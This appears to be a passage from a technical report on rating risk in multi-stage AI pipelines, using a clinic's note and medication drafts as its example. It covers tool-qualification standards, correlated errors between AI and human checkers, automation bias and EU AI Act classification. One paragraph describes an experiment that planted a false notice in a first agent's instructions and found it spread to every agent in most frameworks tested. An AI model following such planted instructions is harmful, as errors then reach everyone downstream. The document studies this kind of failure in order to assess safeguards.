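Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's circular *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a company that wants to reuse old software in a new installation must compare the level the software was built to with the level the new installation requires. If the old level is too low, the company has to bring the software's development up to standard, even if it doesn't plan to change any code. It also has to review the software's service history. A clinic could adopt almost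 the same rule, comparing a stage's present level with the severity of a new use before anyone connects the stage's existing output to that use.

### How safety standards rate software tools

The car and aircraft levels apply to parts of the finished product. An intermediate output often more closely resembles the output of engineers' software tools, such as compilers, code generators and test programs. These tools are not installed in the product, but an error in a tool's output can end up there, or a tool can fail to catch an error made elsewhere. The standards therefore rate a tool by how its output is used.

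Under ISO 26262, engineers first rate a software tool's impact. The rating is TI1 if a malfunction could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one, and TI2 otherwise. They then rate how likely someone or something is to prevent or detect the tool's wrong output. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* lists the tool error detection levels as TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for everything else.

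The two answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL). TI1 always leads to TCL1. TI2 leads to TCL1, TCL2 or TCL3, matching the detection class. Qualification means gathering evidence that a tool is dependable enough for a particular job. It is mandatory at TCL2 and TCL3 but not needed at TCL1.

itemis' *Tool qualification*, a software vendor's glossary, lists four ways to qualify a tool: rely on a record of past use, evaluate how the maker developed it, validate it by testing, or develop it to a safety standard. Which of these the standard recommends depends on both the TCL and the ASIL of the software, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA support for ISO 26262 tool qualification*. Severity comes in only at this last step. The TCL describes whether an error could get through, and the ASIL describes how bad that would be. A tool can also have different confidence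 levels in different jobs, even within one project.

In aviation, DO-178C covers tools, and its companion document, DO-330, describes how to qualify them. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) explains that a tool needs qualification when developers rely on its output without fully verifying it by hand. How strict the qualification must be depends on the software level and on three criteria. LDRA's *DO 330 Test Tool Qualification Technical Briefing* lists these criteria and the resulting tool qualification levels (TQLs), of which TQL-1 is the strictest.

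| Criterion | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output becomes part of the aircraft's software | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Tool could miss an error, and developers cut other work because of it | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Tool could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A code generator belongs in the first row because its errors go directly into the aircraft, while a program that checks code against the house style belongs in the last row.

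Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, explains the middle row by the principle that aviation software should pass through several verification filters. If a developer uses a tool's good results as a reason to remove another filter, more depends on the tool, so for software at levels A and B it has to meet a higher standard. A developer who can't qualify the tool to that standard may still use it at TQL-5, but has to put the filter back. The software check on the clinic's drafts belongs in the last row while clinicians read every draft carefully, because it is then one filter among several. If a manager tells them to skim because the software has already checked the drafts, the check moves to the middle row, even though the software hasn't changed.

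Pothon also describes how DO-330 divides the work between the tool's maker and its user. The user decides whether the tool needs qualification and to what level, specifies what the tool must do, and tests it in the environment where it will run. The maker can't do any of this alone, because it doesn't know what the user will stop checking.

The rating can go back a further step, to the tools used to make other tools. FAS's *FTP1009*, a discussion paper from an aviation software forum, says that tools used to develop or verify a TQL-1 to TQL-4 tool also need qualification if nobody verifies their output, but that tools used to develop or verify a TQL-5 tool do not. AI systems have no agreed limit on how far back the rating should go. The clinic might ask about the program that a vendor uses to score its note model before release, but it would have to decide for itself how much further to go.

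### A language model that writes code

Suppose a carmaker has a language model write part of its braking software, which is ASIL D. A team might classify it like this.

| What the team does with the model | Impact | Detection | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses it to draft a sales presentation | TI1 | Not needed | TCL1 |
| Has it write code, which engineers review in full and test separately | TI2 | TD1 | TCL1 |
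| Has it write code, with tests that catch many errors but not all | TI2 | TD2 | TCL2 |
| Has it write both the code and the only tests | TI2 | TD3 | TCL3 |

The case in the last row is dangerous because the model may misread a requirement and repeat the error in the test. If the brakes should engage at 5 metres but both the code and the test use 5 feet, the code will pass.

If a model wrote code for a level A function in an aircraft, it would have to be qualified at TQL-1 unless people fully verified the code. TQL-1 requires about as much rigour as level A software, and developers must be able to trace the tool's requirements down to its code. It's hard to see how anyone could do that tracing for a language model, whose behaviour comes from billions of trained weights. ELISA's *Introduction AI based tooling* (2026), slides from a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, raises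 the related problem that AI results are probabilistic, while qualified tools are expected to be predictable. It concludes that a human has to stay in the loop until the qualification standard changes.

So for now the practical choice is to verify the output, which shifts work to the reviewers. *Large Language Models in Code Co-generation for Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes automatic sanity checks on code for driver assistance and automated driving to reduce that work, and compares six models. Slotosch (2025), in *An AI-Based Toolchain Vision for Developing Safety Critical and Compliant Systems*, goes further and assigns the architecture, code, tests and reviews to AI tools. He classifies every tool under ISO 26262 and relies on traditional measures such as static analysis and code coverage, leaving only a few human interventions. He describes the concept as mainly theoretical.

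Such measures probably do not justify TD1. Static analysis finds certain kinds of faulty construction, and coverage shows which lines the tests ran. Neither would detect the confusion of feet and metres, because the code is well formed and the tests run every line. To justify TD1, the expected results of the tests would at least have to come from a source other than the model.

Starting with an AI reviewer is a more cautious approach. ELISA's *Applying AI to safety critical product development* (2026) describes AI reviewers for the software requirements of DriveOS, an operating system for cars. The project classifies these reviewers as a tool under ISO 26262. It plans to add AI generation later, supervised by AI reviewers that are supervised by people. This order makes sense when the AI is assessed as a tool, because a generator can add errors, whereas a reviewer that misses an error leaves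 engineers no worse off if they go on reviewing the requirements as before. The advantage disappears if the engineers start to rely on the reviewer.

The clinic can ask the same questions about its notes. When the medication stage copies a dose from a note into a draft, the note's text becomes part of the product, as generated code does. When staff use a note only to find the date of a visit, an error in the note can't reach a patient. The clinic's job is harder than the carmaker's in one way, because engineers can keep a compiler at one version for years, but the clinic can't do this with a note model that its vendor updates.

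### When an accurate label gives the wrong risk

The tool standards address whether an error could get through, and the expected-harm score counts errors. Neither covers an output, like the chest-pain label described earlier, that is correct but leaves out something needed for the decision. Humpherys and Jones use "hardening" to mean replacing a set of probabilities with the most likely label, and they distinguish two mistakes that follow from it.

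The label "stomach or gullet complaint" discards the other possible causes. Among 1,000 patients with the same probabilities as the one with chest pain, about 56 would die or have a cardiac arrest within 30 days. Torn aortas would account for 20 of those events, although the model gives that cause a probability of only 4%.

The other mistake is to treat patients labelled with a condition as if they certainly had it. People who really have reflux are at low risk, but people whom a model labels as having reflux are at higher risk, because some of them have torn aortas that the model missed. A later stage that receives only labels can avoid this mistake by estimating risk from the outcomes of labelled patients, but it can't recover the differences between patients with the same label.

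Their second example comes from breast imaging. Radiologists put a finding in category 3, "probably benign", if the chance of cancer is no more than about 2%, and doctors commonly keep such findings under observation. Category 4A covers chances above 2% and up to 10%, and doctors generally recommend taking a tissue sample. Suppose a model gives a 70% probability that an expert would choose category 3 and 30% that the expert would choose 4A, and that 1% of category 3 findings and 6% of 4A findings are cancers. The chance of cancer is then

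0.70 × 0.01 + 0.30 × 0.06 = 0.025

The most likely category is 3, so the label is right, but the 2.5% risk is above that category's 2% limit. The risk stays above 2% until the model is 80% sure of category 3. Humpherys and Jones's point is that the next stage shouldn't treat "category 3" as meaning "less than 2%". They don't conclude that the finding belongs in 4A, since the categories describe what a radiologist sees and aren't meant for sorting findings by calculated risk.

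The same output can also mean different things in different places. Suppose the developers trained the model where 90% of these findings were category 3, and a clinic uses it where only 60% are. For the same image and model, correcting for this difference changes the probabilities from 70% and 30% to 28% and 72%, raises the risk to 4.6%, and makes 4A the most likely category.

The label alone is enough when the discarded probability is too small to change the decision. In the imaging example, the discarded 30% can change the risk by at most 0.30 × (0.06 − 0.01), or 1.5 percentage points. Based on the label alone, the risk is 1%, one point below the ceiling, so the discarded 30% could change the decision. If the model were 90% sure, the discarded 10% could add at most half a point, and the decision would be the same.

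The paper's most useful quantity for a rating is the disagreement rate, how often a decision based on the label differs from one based on all the probabilities. A developer can measure it without waiting for patient outcomes. Suppose the clinic's billing stage turns "chest pain, probably reflux" into the code for reflux, and an insurer that reads only the code refuses 5 heart scans a month that it would otherwise have paid for. A test of the billing stage would find no errors, because the code matches the leading diagnosis. But a refused scan could lead to a death, so the billing stage should be rated 4 under the maximum rule. With the medication weight of 1,000, the refusals would also add 5,000 to its score, more than the 2,000 for wrong charges.

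The imaging numbers are also hypothetical, and small errors in them could change the result. If the true cancer rate in each category could be half a percentage point lower than assumed, the risk might be only 2.0%. Passing on the full probabilities can do worse than a well-chosen label when patients with the same condition differ a lot in risk. It is still unclear whether doctors make better decisions when they see probabilities.

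A stage that can't pass on everything can at least report how much it left out. In the chest-pain case, suppose the insurer receives only the two harmless causes, which have a combined probability of 70%. If its software rescales them to 100%, the calculated risk is 0.1% and the insurer refuses the scan. If the stage also reports that the other 30% belongs to unlisted causes with risks between 10% and 50%, the software can calculate a risk between 3.1% and 15.1%. Even the lower figure is above the insurer's 2% threshold, so the insurer can approve the scan without seeing the full list.

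## How much later checks may lower the rating

A rater who works out a residual rating can easily give later checks too much credit. A check deserves credit only for errors it can still detect. If a second check tends to miss the same errors as the first, it also deserves less credit than its own test results would justify.

In the clinic's event tree, 20 errors a month reach the medication drafts. The software misses half of them and the doctor misses a fifth of those 10, which leaves 2 wrong orders. Suppose the doctor's 20% miss rate comes from a test in which doctors looked for a mixture of errors without any software. The clinic can multiply the two rates only if the checks are independent, meaning that doctors catch the errors the software misses as often as they catch the others.

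The doctor's 20% miss rate may well not hold for the errors that the software lets through. Suppose the software stops any dose outside the normal range. Of the 20 errors, 10 are glaring, such as a tenfold overdose, and 10 are plausible, such as 20 mg instead of 40 mg of a drug that doctors prescribe in both strengths. The software stops only the glaring errors, which any doctor would also have noticed. If the doctor misses 4 of the 10 plausible errors, the doctor's miss rate over all 20 is still 20%, but 4 wrong orders remain instead of 2. With these two miss rates, no more than 4 can remain, because the doctor misses only 4 errors in total. But if doctors also read less carefully because they trust the software, and so miss 60% of the errors it lets through, 6 wrong orders remain.

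The difference can change the rating. With the weights and example cut-offs from the previous section, 2 wrong orders a month give the note stage a residual score of 4,200, including billing and the archive, for a rating of 2. With 4 wrong orders the score is 6,200, and with 6 it is 8,200. Either score would raise the rating to 3.

### An experiment with checks at every handoff

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested checks at different points in a chain of four language models that writes financial reports. A "researcher" extracts figures from company filings, an "analyst" calculates changes and ratios, a "writer" turns them into prose, and a "reviewer" checks for inconsistencies. Each model receives only the previous model's text. Singh and Pawar planted 346 errors in the researcher's answers to 140 questions, changing dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%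 and percentages by 3–12 percentage points.

In one example, a company's cost of goods is given as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The analyst uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the writer attributes the rise to supply-chain trouble, and the reviewer, who has no filings to check the report against, approves it.

In the first experiment, Singh and Pawar tried two ways of finding errors in each model's output. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge to look for suspicious claims, without giving it the right answers. They also used a simple program to compare the numbers with reference values.

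| Output examined | GPT-4o | Number matching | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

Detection falls most at the analyst, where plain figures become ratios and percentage changes. The clinic could face the same problem, since it's easier to compare "40 mg a day" in a note with the recording than to work back to that dose from an order for 90 tablets.

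Part of the fall may be harmless, because nobody can detect an error that has dropped out of the text. In a later experiment with a different model and no checks, about 39% of the planted values had disappeared by the final report. Singh and Pawar count 82 errors (23.7%) as surviving undetected in the first experiment, but some of these may have disappeared too. Even when a wrong figure disappears, though, a growth rate calculated from it can stay in the report.

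The third experiment compared three versions of a chain built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. With no checks, 60.7% of the errors remained in the final report. With one number-matching check after the last model, 58.4% remained. The third version ran the same kind of check at each of the three handoffs, with an instruction for the next model to correct any wrong figure, and only 16.2% remained. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than its method.

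But the end check ran on a finished report that nobody sent back for correction, so the share of surviving errors could hardly change, however many the check found. The early and late checks therefore differed in whether they could correct errors, as well as in timing. In the first experiment, number matching still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's output, so an end check that could return a report might do far better than 58.4%. The clinic's doctor is an end check that can correct errors, because a doctor can change a draft before signing it. As in the experiment, detection didn't lead to correction when an NHS worker noticed the false diagnoses in the London man's record but saved the uncorrected version.

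### Why the miss rates don't multiply

The three handoff checks caught 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors. To predict how many errors survive, Singh and Pawar multiply the miss rates:

0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106

They compare this 10.6% with the 16.2% that actually survived and put the gap down to things like rounding and changes of unit. A more direct comparison is with the share of errors that all three checks missed, which was 23.1%, more than twice the prediction. (Fewer errors survived than got past the checks, presumably because some dropped out of the text by themselves.)

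The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors and all three together caught 76.9%, so the second and third added only 1.5 percentage points. If the second check had been independent of the first, it would have caught about half of what the first missed, or nearly 13% of all the errors. The overlap is to be expected, since all three checks match numbers in the same way. If the first check fails to recognise "71200" as $71.2 billion, the second is likely to fail too.

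The 10.7% figure for the third check also understates how well it worked. It appears to be a share of all 346 errors, but only about a quarter of them were still in the text by then, and the check may have caught as many as four in ten of those. A rater would be wrong to take the 89.3% miss rate as proof that late checks are almost useless, because it seems to include errors that earlier checks had already caught.

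Catching the same error twice may also have helped. After the first check, the analyst's output still contained 70.2% of the planted errors, so the analyst evidently ignored many of the corrections. After the second check, the writer's output contained 24.6%, compared with 65.9% without any checks. For the rating, the clinic should count only the errors its checks remove, because a flagged dose that stays in the draft can still harm somebody.

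Removing an error can also leave a gap. In 87 of 266 interventions, the wrong figure disappeared but the right one never replaced it. If that happened to a dose, the medication stage might fill in a common dose, a failure listed in the HAZOP table.

The percentages from this experiment won't carry over to a clinic. GPT-4o-mini, which ran the first chain, and Gemini 2.5 Flash are small and now old. The planted errors were all numerical, and Singh and Pawar didn't test changes below 5%, which they expect the checks to catch less often. The number-matching program also had the right answers, while a clinic has only the recording and the patient's record. But the overlap between checks is a general problem, and multiplying miss rates would have hidden it here.

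### When later stages repair errors

Later models in a chain can correct earlier errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) ran 500 chains of two or three language models on ten general topics, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. It scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported or false claims. In the three-model chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first answer to 0.272 for the last. The study also tracked individual claims from one model to the next, and counted 35.2% as corrected and 7.3% as worse.

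The repairs lowered factual accuracy from 0.789 to 0.769, because the models also deleted or spoiled some correct statements. The averages imply that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B always went last in the main runs, so part of the improvement could come from the choice of models. Probably not all of it does, because in a separate test of six orders, the final score was between 0.263 and 0.338 whichever model came last, compared with 0.417 for a single model.

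The later models in these chains saw the original question and every earlier answer, and the questions were about things a language model may know. Singh and Pawar's models saw only the previous text, and few models would know a particular company's costs from memory. A dose a doctor mentioned on Monday is more like the company's costs, so a later stage in the clinic can't be expected to correct an error in it without the recording or some other record of what the doctor said.

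*Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* describes a small test on simulated medical visits in which an interpreter made 20 errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and another carried 12. The scribes repeated 8 and 10 of the 10 errors in which the interpreter misreported the patient, but only 3 and 2 of the 10 in which the interpreter misreported the doctor. This is probably because the scribes could use the doctor's own words but had only the interpreter's version of the patient's. Ten errors of each kind is a small sample, but the gap is large.

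A reviewing model can also damage correct work. Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, gave multiple-choice questions to a "planner", an "executor" and a "critic", and recorded whether each model repaired a wrong answer or spoiled a right one. Claude Sonnet 4 repaired 10.01% and spoiled 0.25% as the executor. As the critic it repaired 3.04% and spoiled 1.90%, so more than half of the benefit was lost. (The paper doesn't explain what these are percentages of.)

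The results for GPT-4o in all three roles are more useful to a rater. On the programming questions, the final accuracy was 88.98%, the same as GPT-4o's average accuracy as a planner, and on the logic questions both figures were 71.38%. Two further passes by the same model produced no net improvement on either test. On the third test, made up of exam questions, accuracy rose from about 60% to 77%, so a model can sometimes correct its own mistakes.

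When Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro reviewed GPT-4o's plans instead, accuracy rose to 99.21% on the programming questions and 80.57% on the logic questions. Gemini alone scored 99.21% and 84.45%, so a better checker explains the improvement at least as well as the independence gained by mixing models. Seeing the other models' answers may even have lowered Gemini's accuracy on the logic questions. Some numbers in the text and tables don't match, so a rater shouldn't rely on small differences.

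Calling a stage a reviewer also does not guarantee that it will stop errors. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested six software frameworks for building systems of agents by planting an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. In five of the frameworks, including some with reviewer or quality-assurance roles, every agent adopted the error. This is a harsh test, because models normally follow their instructions and a reviewer without another source has little reason to doubt such a notice.

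How far an error spread also depended on where it started. In two frameworks where a supervisor agent passes work to several worker agents, an error planted in the supervisor reached every agent, while one planted in a worker reached 15.9% of agents in one framework and 9.7% in the other.

In the clinic, the note feeds everything else, so a check on the note protects every later use. The software check on the medication drafts protects only the orders, so the rater should give it no credit for billing or the referral letters, even if it catches every wrong dose. The rater should therefore give credit separately for each path from the note to an end use.

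### How often different models miss the same errors

A common remedy for shared mistakes is to have a model from another company check the work. Singh and Pawar's second experiment provides data on how well this works, although they used it only to compare the models' detection rates. Four models looked for the same 346 errors in the researcher's output, without access to the right answers. For each pair of models, the table compares the number of errors both missed with the number expected if their misses were independent.

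| Pair of models | Missed by both | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73 | 46 |
| Llama 3 70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72 | 41 |
| Llama 3 70B and Qwen3.5 | 38 | 22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 | 45 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3.5 | 30 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5 | 25 | 11 |

The four models come from different companies, but for every pair, the number of errors that both models missed was 1.6 to 2.4 times what it would be if their misses were independent. Gemini missed 27% of all the errors but 67% of those that Qwen missed (30 of 45). A rater who knew only their separate miss rates would expect the pair to let through 3.6% of the errors, but it let through 8.7%.

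The errors that get past both models are probably the plausible ones. The four models found 71–98% of the wrong percentages but only 49–86% of the wrong dollar amounts, because a large company's costs could easily be 15% higher or lower. A better model doesn't help much with errors that can't be spotted without the source.

Other tests also find that models share mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. The rate was higher for models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and for more accurate models. If the clinic buys a more accurate model to check its notes, that model may therefore share more of the note stage's mistakes.

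In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. Weak models could account for some of the vote's lower accuracy, but adding more models to a vote still wouldn't necessarily make the clinic's result safer.

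*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, while 0.1 to 0.3 is typical among human forecasters. Forecasting errors are only a rough guide to how models would perform as checkers, because an event that surprises everybody makes all the forecasts wrong in the same direction. A clinic couldn't use these correlations to work out how many wrong doses two models would both miss.

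### What a checking model looks for

The result of a check also depends on the instructions. *One note in three* (2026), an audit of three AI scribes in use, had AI models propose 13,678 possible errors and dropped those of little importance. It then gave the remaining 5,898 to two models from different families, with instructions to reject every one they could defensibly reject. Only 618 remained. With the same model, evidence and settings, changing only the review instruction raised the share of proposed errors that the model confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. Under the same strict instruction, one of the two models flagged 54.8% of the sampled notes and the other 27.8%.

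A vendor's claim that its checker "catches 80% of errors" means little unless the vendor also states what instruction the checker was given and what counted as an error. A checker told to be lenient will miss more errors, and one told to be strict may flag so many good notes that doctors stop looking at the flags.

Some errors are also harder for a model to find. As its title suggests, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) is about models that check what a clinical note contains but overlook what it leaves out. Under one of the prompts it reproduces, the judge must consider each thing in the note that is worded differently from the transcript. A judge working this way could easily miss an allergy left out of the note, because there is no sentence about it to examine. The clinic's doctors are likely to miss it too if they read only the draft.

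Two tests on radiology reports produced very different results. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*, a review, describes an experiment by Gertz and colleagues in which GPT-4 found 82.7% of the errors planted in 200 reports. These included omissions, spelling mistakes and confusions of left and right. In *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors*, the researchers made four copies of each of 256 reports and planted one clinical error, such as an inconsistent diagnosis or an inappropriate recommendation, in each of the 1,024 copies. The models did badly. The models in both tests are old, so current ones may do better. But a good result on spelling and left-right errors doesn't justify lowering a rating on the assumption that the checker will catch a wrong diagnosis.

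### How well people catch errors in AI drafts

In the experiment by Gertz and colleagues, senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors, while the attending physicians and residents found 80.0%. They missed 11% to 20%, which makes the clinic's figure of 20% look reasonable. But they were taking part in a test of error detection, not reviewing AI drafts they were about to sign.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms with suggested categories that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

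| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, correct suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced readers misclassified 54.5% of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong, compared with 17.7% when it was correct. A jump from 20% to 60% in the clinic is therefore plausible. However, the AI system was simulated, and the radiologists were classifying images, which differs from a clinician reading a draft order for a patient they have just seen. The review warns against applying the figures directly to practice.

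*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports a similar result from a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals. Wrong AI advice made them less accurate than they were without advice. The review also says that people defer to an AI system more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations from the system don't reliably help. This is another reason to show the doctor the relevant sentence from the recording instead of having the medication stage justify its draft.

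The clinic can't look up a miss rate for AI-written notes. *From authoring to editing*, which proposes a set of skills for trainees who use scribes, points out that the published studies measure time saved and the burden on doctors. They don't establish how well doctors find errors in the notes, or even whether doctors review them. A law or contract may require a person to approve each order, but that doesn't show how many errors the person catches.

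### What to ask for before giving credit

How much a later check may lower the rating depends first on what the check compares the output with. A reviewer who sees only the draft can catch an impossible dose but not a plausible wrong one. If the reviewer has no source that would reveal an error, the check should not lower the rating for that error, however good the reviewing model or doctor is.

The assessor should also ask what happens after a check flags a draft. Someone should be able to show, from logs or a test, that the draft goes no further until a person or program corrects it, and that the right value reaches the final order.

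The best evidence on whether the checks depend on each other comes from testing them all together. Suppose the clinic plants 200 errors in notes for test patients and sends the drafts through the normal software and signing queue. The doctors agree to the test in advance but don't know which drafts belong to it, and the clinic stops any test order before it reaches the pharmacy. The errors include plausible but wrong doses, missing allergies and glaring mistakes, in roughly the proportions that the clinic finds in its real notes.

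If 60 of the 200 errors end up in signed orders, 30% get past both checks. At that rate, the 20 faulty notes a month lead to 6 wrong orders, though with a sample of this size the true figure could reasonably be anywhere from 5 to 7. The 30% already reflects any dependence between the checks, so the clinic doesn't have to estimate that separately. It should still record which check caught each error. If the software catches 100 and the doctors catch 40 of the remaining 100, the doctors miss 60% of what the software lets through, and the clinic can look at what those 60 errors have in common.

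It should also run some correct drafts from test patients through the same process and count how many the checks spoil or delay. As with Barrak's critic, a check that repairs 3 drafts in a hundred and damages 2 is worth much less than one that repairs 3 and damages none.

Many clinics will have only separate test results for each check, in which case the assessor can give credit for the better check alone. With miss rates of 50% and 20%, the assessor would count 4 missed wrong orders a month instead of 2. Four is the most that could get through, however much the checks' misses overlap, if both rates hold in daily use. The 20% may not hold if the clinic measured it before the software arrived, so the clinic needs to retest the doctors with the software running. If nobody has tested either check, the residual rating should equal the inherited one.

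## How EU law classifies a component of a larger AI system

If a test shows that the clinic's doctors catch most wrong drafts, the clinic can lower its residual rating, but the system's class under the AI Act would stay the same. The Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and places many of its duties on companies that provide or use "high-risk" systems. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose, which is the use its provider says it is for. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market.

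A system can be high-risk because it is a product covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, or a safety component of such a product. This applies only if the product has to pass an assessment by an outside body. A system can also be high-risk because its intended purpose appears in Annex III of the Act, a closed list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, policing and essential services such as credit.

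Annex III doesn't list clinical notes or drug orders, so the clinic's system would be high-risk only as a medical device (or part of one) that needs an outside assessment. The dispute over components is mostly about Annex III, so suppose the clinic also buys software to help it hire nurses. One stage extracts facts from each CV, another checks the official register for the applicant's licence, and a third ranks the applicants. Ranking job applicants is an Annex III use, but it is less clear whether the other two stages are also high-risk.

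### The four exceptions

Under Article 6(3) of the Act, a provider can exempt an Annex III system that is meant to do only one of four things:

- **A narrow procedural task**, such as turning free text into structured data, sorting incoming documents into categories or finding duplicates.
- **Improving the result of work that a person has already completed**, such as polishing the wording of a finished text.
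- **Detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them**, such as inconsistencies in a teacher's grading. The system must not replace or influence the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
- **A preparatory task for a later assessment**, such as indexing, searching or linking files.

The fullest guide to these exceptions is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published for comment on 19 May. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

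The Commission reads the exceptions narrowly. Under the exception for narrow procedural tasks, an AI system that handles visa applications can scan documents, file them in fixed folders and mark exact duplicates. It no longer qualifies if it hides documents, labels them "useful" or "less useful", or suggests what to do next. A preparatory task has to come before the assessment and have very little effect on it. A tool that shows an official the relevant rules on public benefits can qualify because it gives general information, but a tool that recommends what to do in a particular case can't.

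A summary of an application is harder to classify. It makes no recommendation, but it omits information by design, and an official who reads only the summary will not see what was left out. By analogy with the visa example, a provider seeking an exemption would probably have to show that the summary doesn't influence the decision.

An Annex III system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exception. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability, health or performance at work. Sorting applicants by age isn't necessarily profiling, but using gaps in their CVs to predict who will stay in the job is. In one of the Commission's examples, a system looks for departures from a company's usual hiring decisions. This could qualify for the pattern-detection exception, but the system is high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters'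 personal characteristics.

Providers decide for themselves whether an exception applies. Before they put the system on the market, they have to document their reasons and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule them and can fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

### When several stages count as one system

Paragraph 75 of the draft matters most for multi-stage systems. If several AI systems form part of a more complex one and their joint outputs materially influence a decision about a person, "the combined configuration is treated as a single AI system". The European Commission's stated aim is to stop providers from avoiding the high-risk class through system design. The rule also covers AI agents whose linked actions together serve a high-risk purpose.

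Under paragraph 90, even a system that performs only a narrow procedural task "will still be classified as high-risk" if it belongs to such a combination. In the hiring software, the stage that extracts facts from CVs might be exempt as a separate product, but it loses the exemption once it feeds the ranking. The effect resembles that of the maximum rule.

Under paragraph 76, procedural or preparatory functions can stay exempt if they are "genuinely separable" and don't structure or feed outputs that materially influence an individual case. Freshfields, a law firm, calls this a limited carve-out. It may be very limited because elsewhere in the draft the Commission describes preparatory tasks as ones that add structure to the inputs of a later assessment. If paragraph 76 is read literally, most of the tasks the exemption is meant to protect could lose it.

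The two passages are easier to reconcile if classification depends on the next step. A stage that organises the file can be preparatory when a person makes the assessment, but it is part of the combined system when another AI stage does. The draft doesn't state this reading explicitly, but most of the examples are consistent with it.

Adding a person to the process doesn't change a system's risk class. According to the Commission, human involvement can't alter what a system is for, and the Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A provider may cite the person's role only as evidence that the system's own task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished work. The doctor's signature likewise doesn't affect the inherited rating. But the Act has no equivalent of the residual rating, so even an excellent reviewer wouldn't take a ranking tool out of the high-risk class.

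### The recruitment examples

The draft contains many examples from recruitment, and some of them differ by a single function.

| What the AI system does | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Scores applicants' answers and ranks them for interview | High-risk |
| Searches CV databases by set criteria and produces a shortlist | High-risk |
| Combines background checks into a low, medium or high risk label | High-risk |
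| Writes a job description and works out the required qualifications itself | High-risk |
| Writes a job description from tasks and qualifications that a recruiter has listed | Exempt |
| Confirms an applicant's professional accreditation with an official register | Exempt |
| Organises facts from CVs in a database that recruiters can search | Exempt |
| Schedules interviews | Exempt |
| Helps an applicant adapt a CV to a vacancy | Not an Annex III use |

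The CV database is exempt and the shortlisting tool is high-risk, but such a tool could easily search that database. If one company sold the two together, the European Commission would presumably treat them as one high-risk system. The database software could be identical whether it was classified alone or as part of that system, just as the clinic's note stage was identical before and after June.

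The scheduler is easier to classify. It acts on a shortlist but sends nothing back to the ranking, so its mistakes can't change who gets onto the list. A rater can check this by following the arrows in a graph of uses. If a recruiter began to treat slow replies to the scheduler as a sign of low interest, the graph would need a new arrow, and the reason for the exemption would no longer hold.

In the background-check example, a caseworker is supposed to review every file, but applicants flagged as "high risk" may be moved down the list or dropped before anyone opens their files. The system would count as high-risk in any case because it profiles people.

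In its CV database example, the Commission calls the database a narrow procedural task but cites the part of Article 6(3) on preparatory tasks. The database is exempt either way, but a provider has to state which exception it relies on.

### The software industry's objection

BSA, a trade association for software companies, wants the Commission to rewrite these passages. In its September 2026 position paper, *Draft Guidelines on Classification of High-Risk Systems Abandon AI Act’s Risk-Based Approach*, BSA argues that a company could acquire the duties of a high-risk provider because a customer built the company's low-risk system into a high-risk one. The company would have had no part in the customer's choice or control over it, and might not even know about it.

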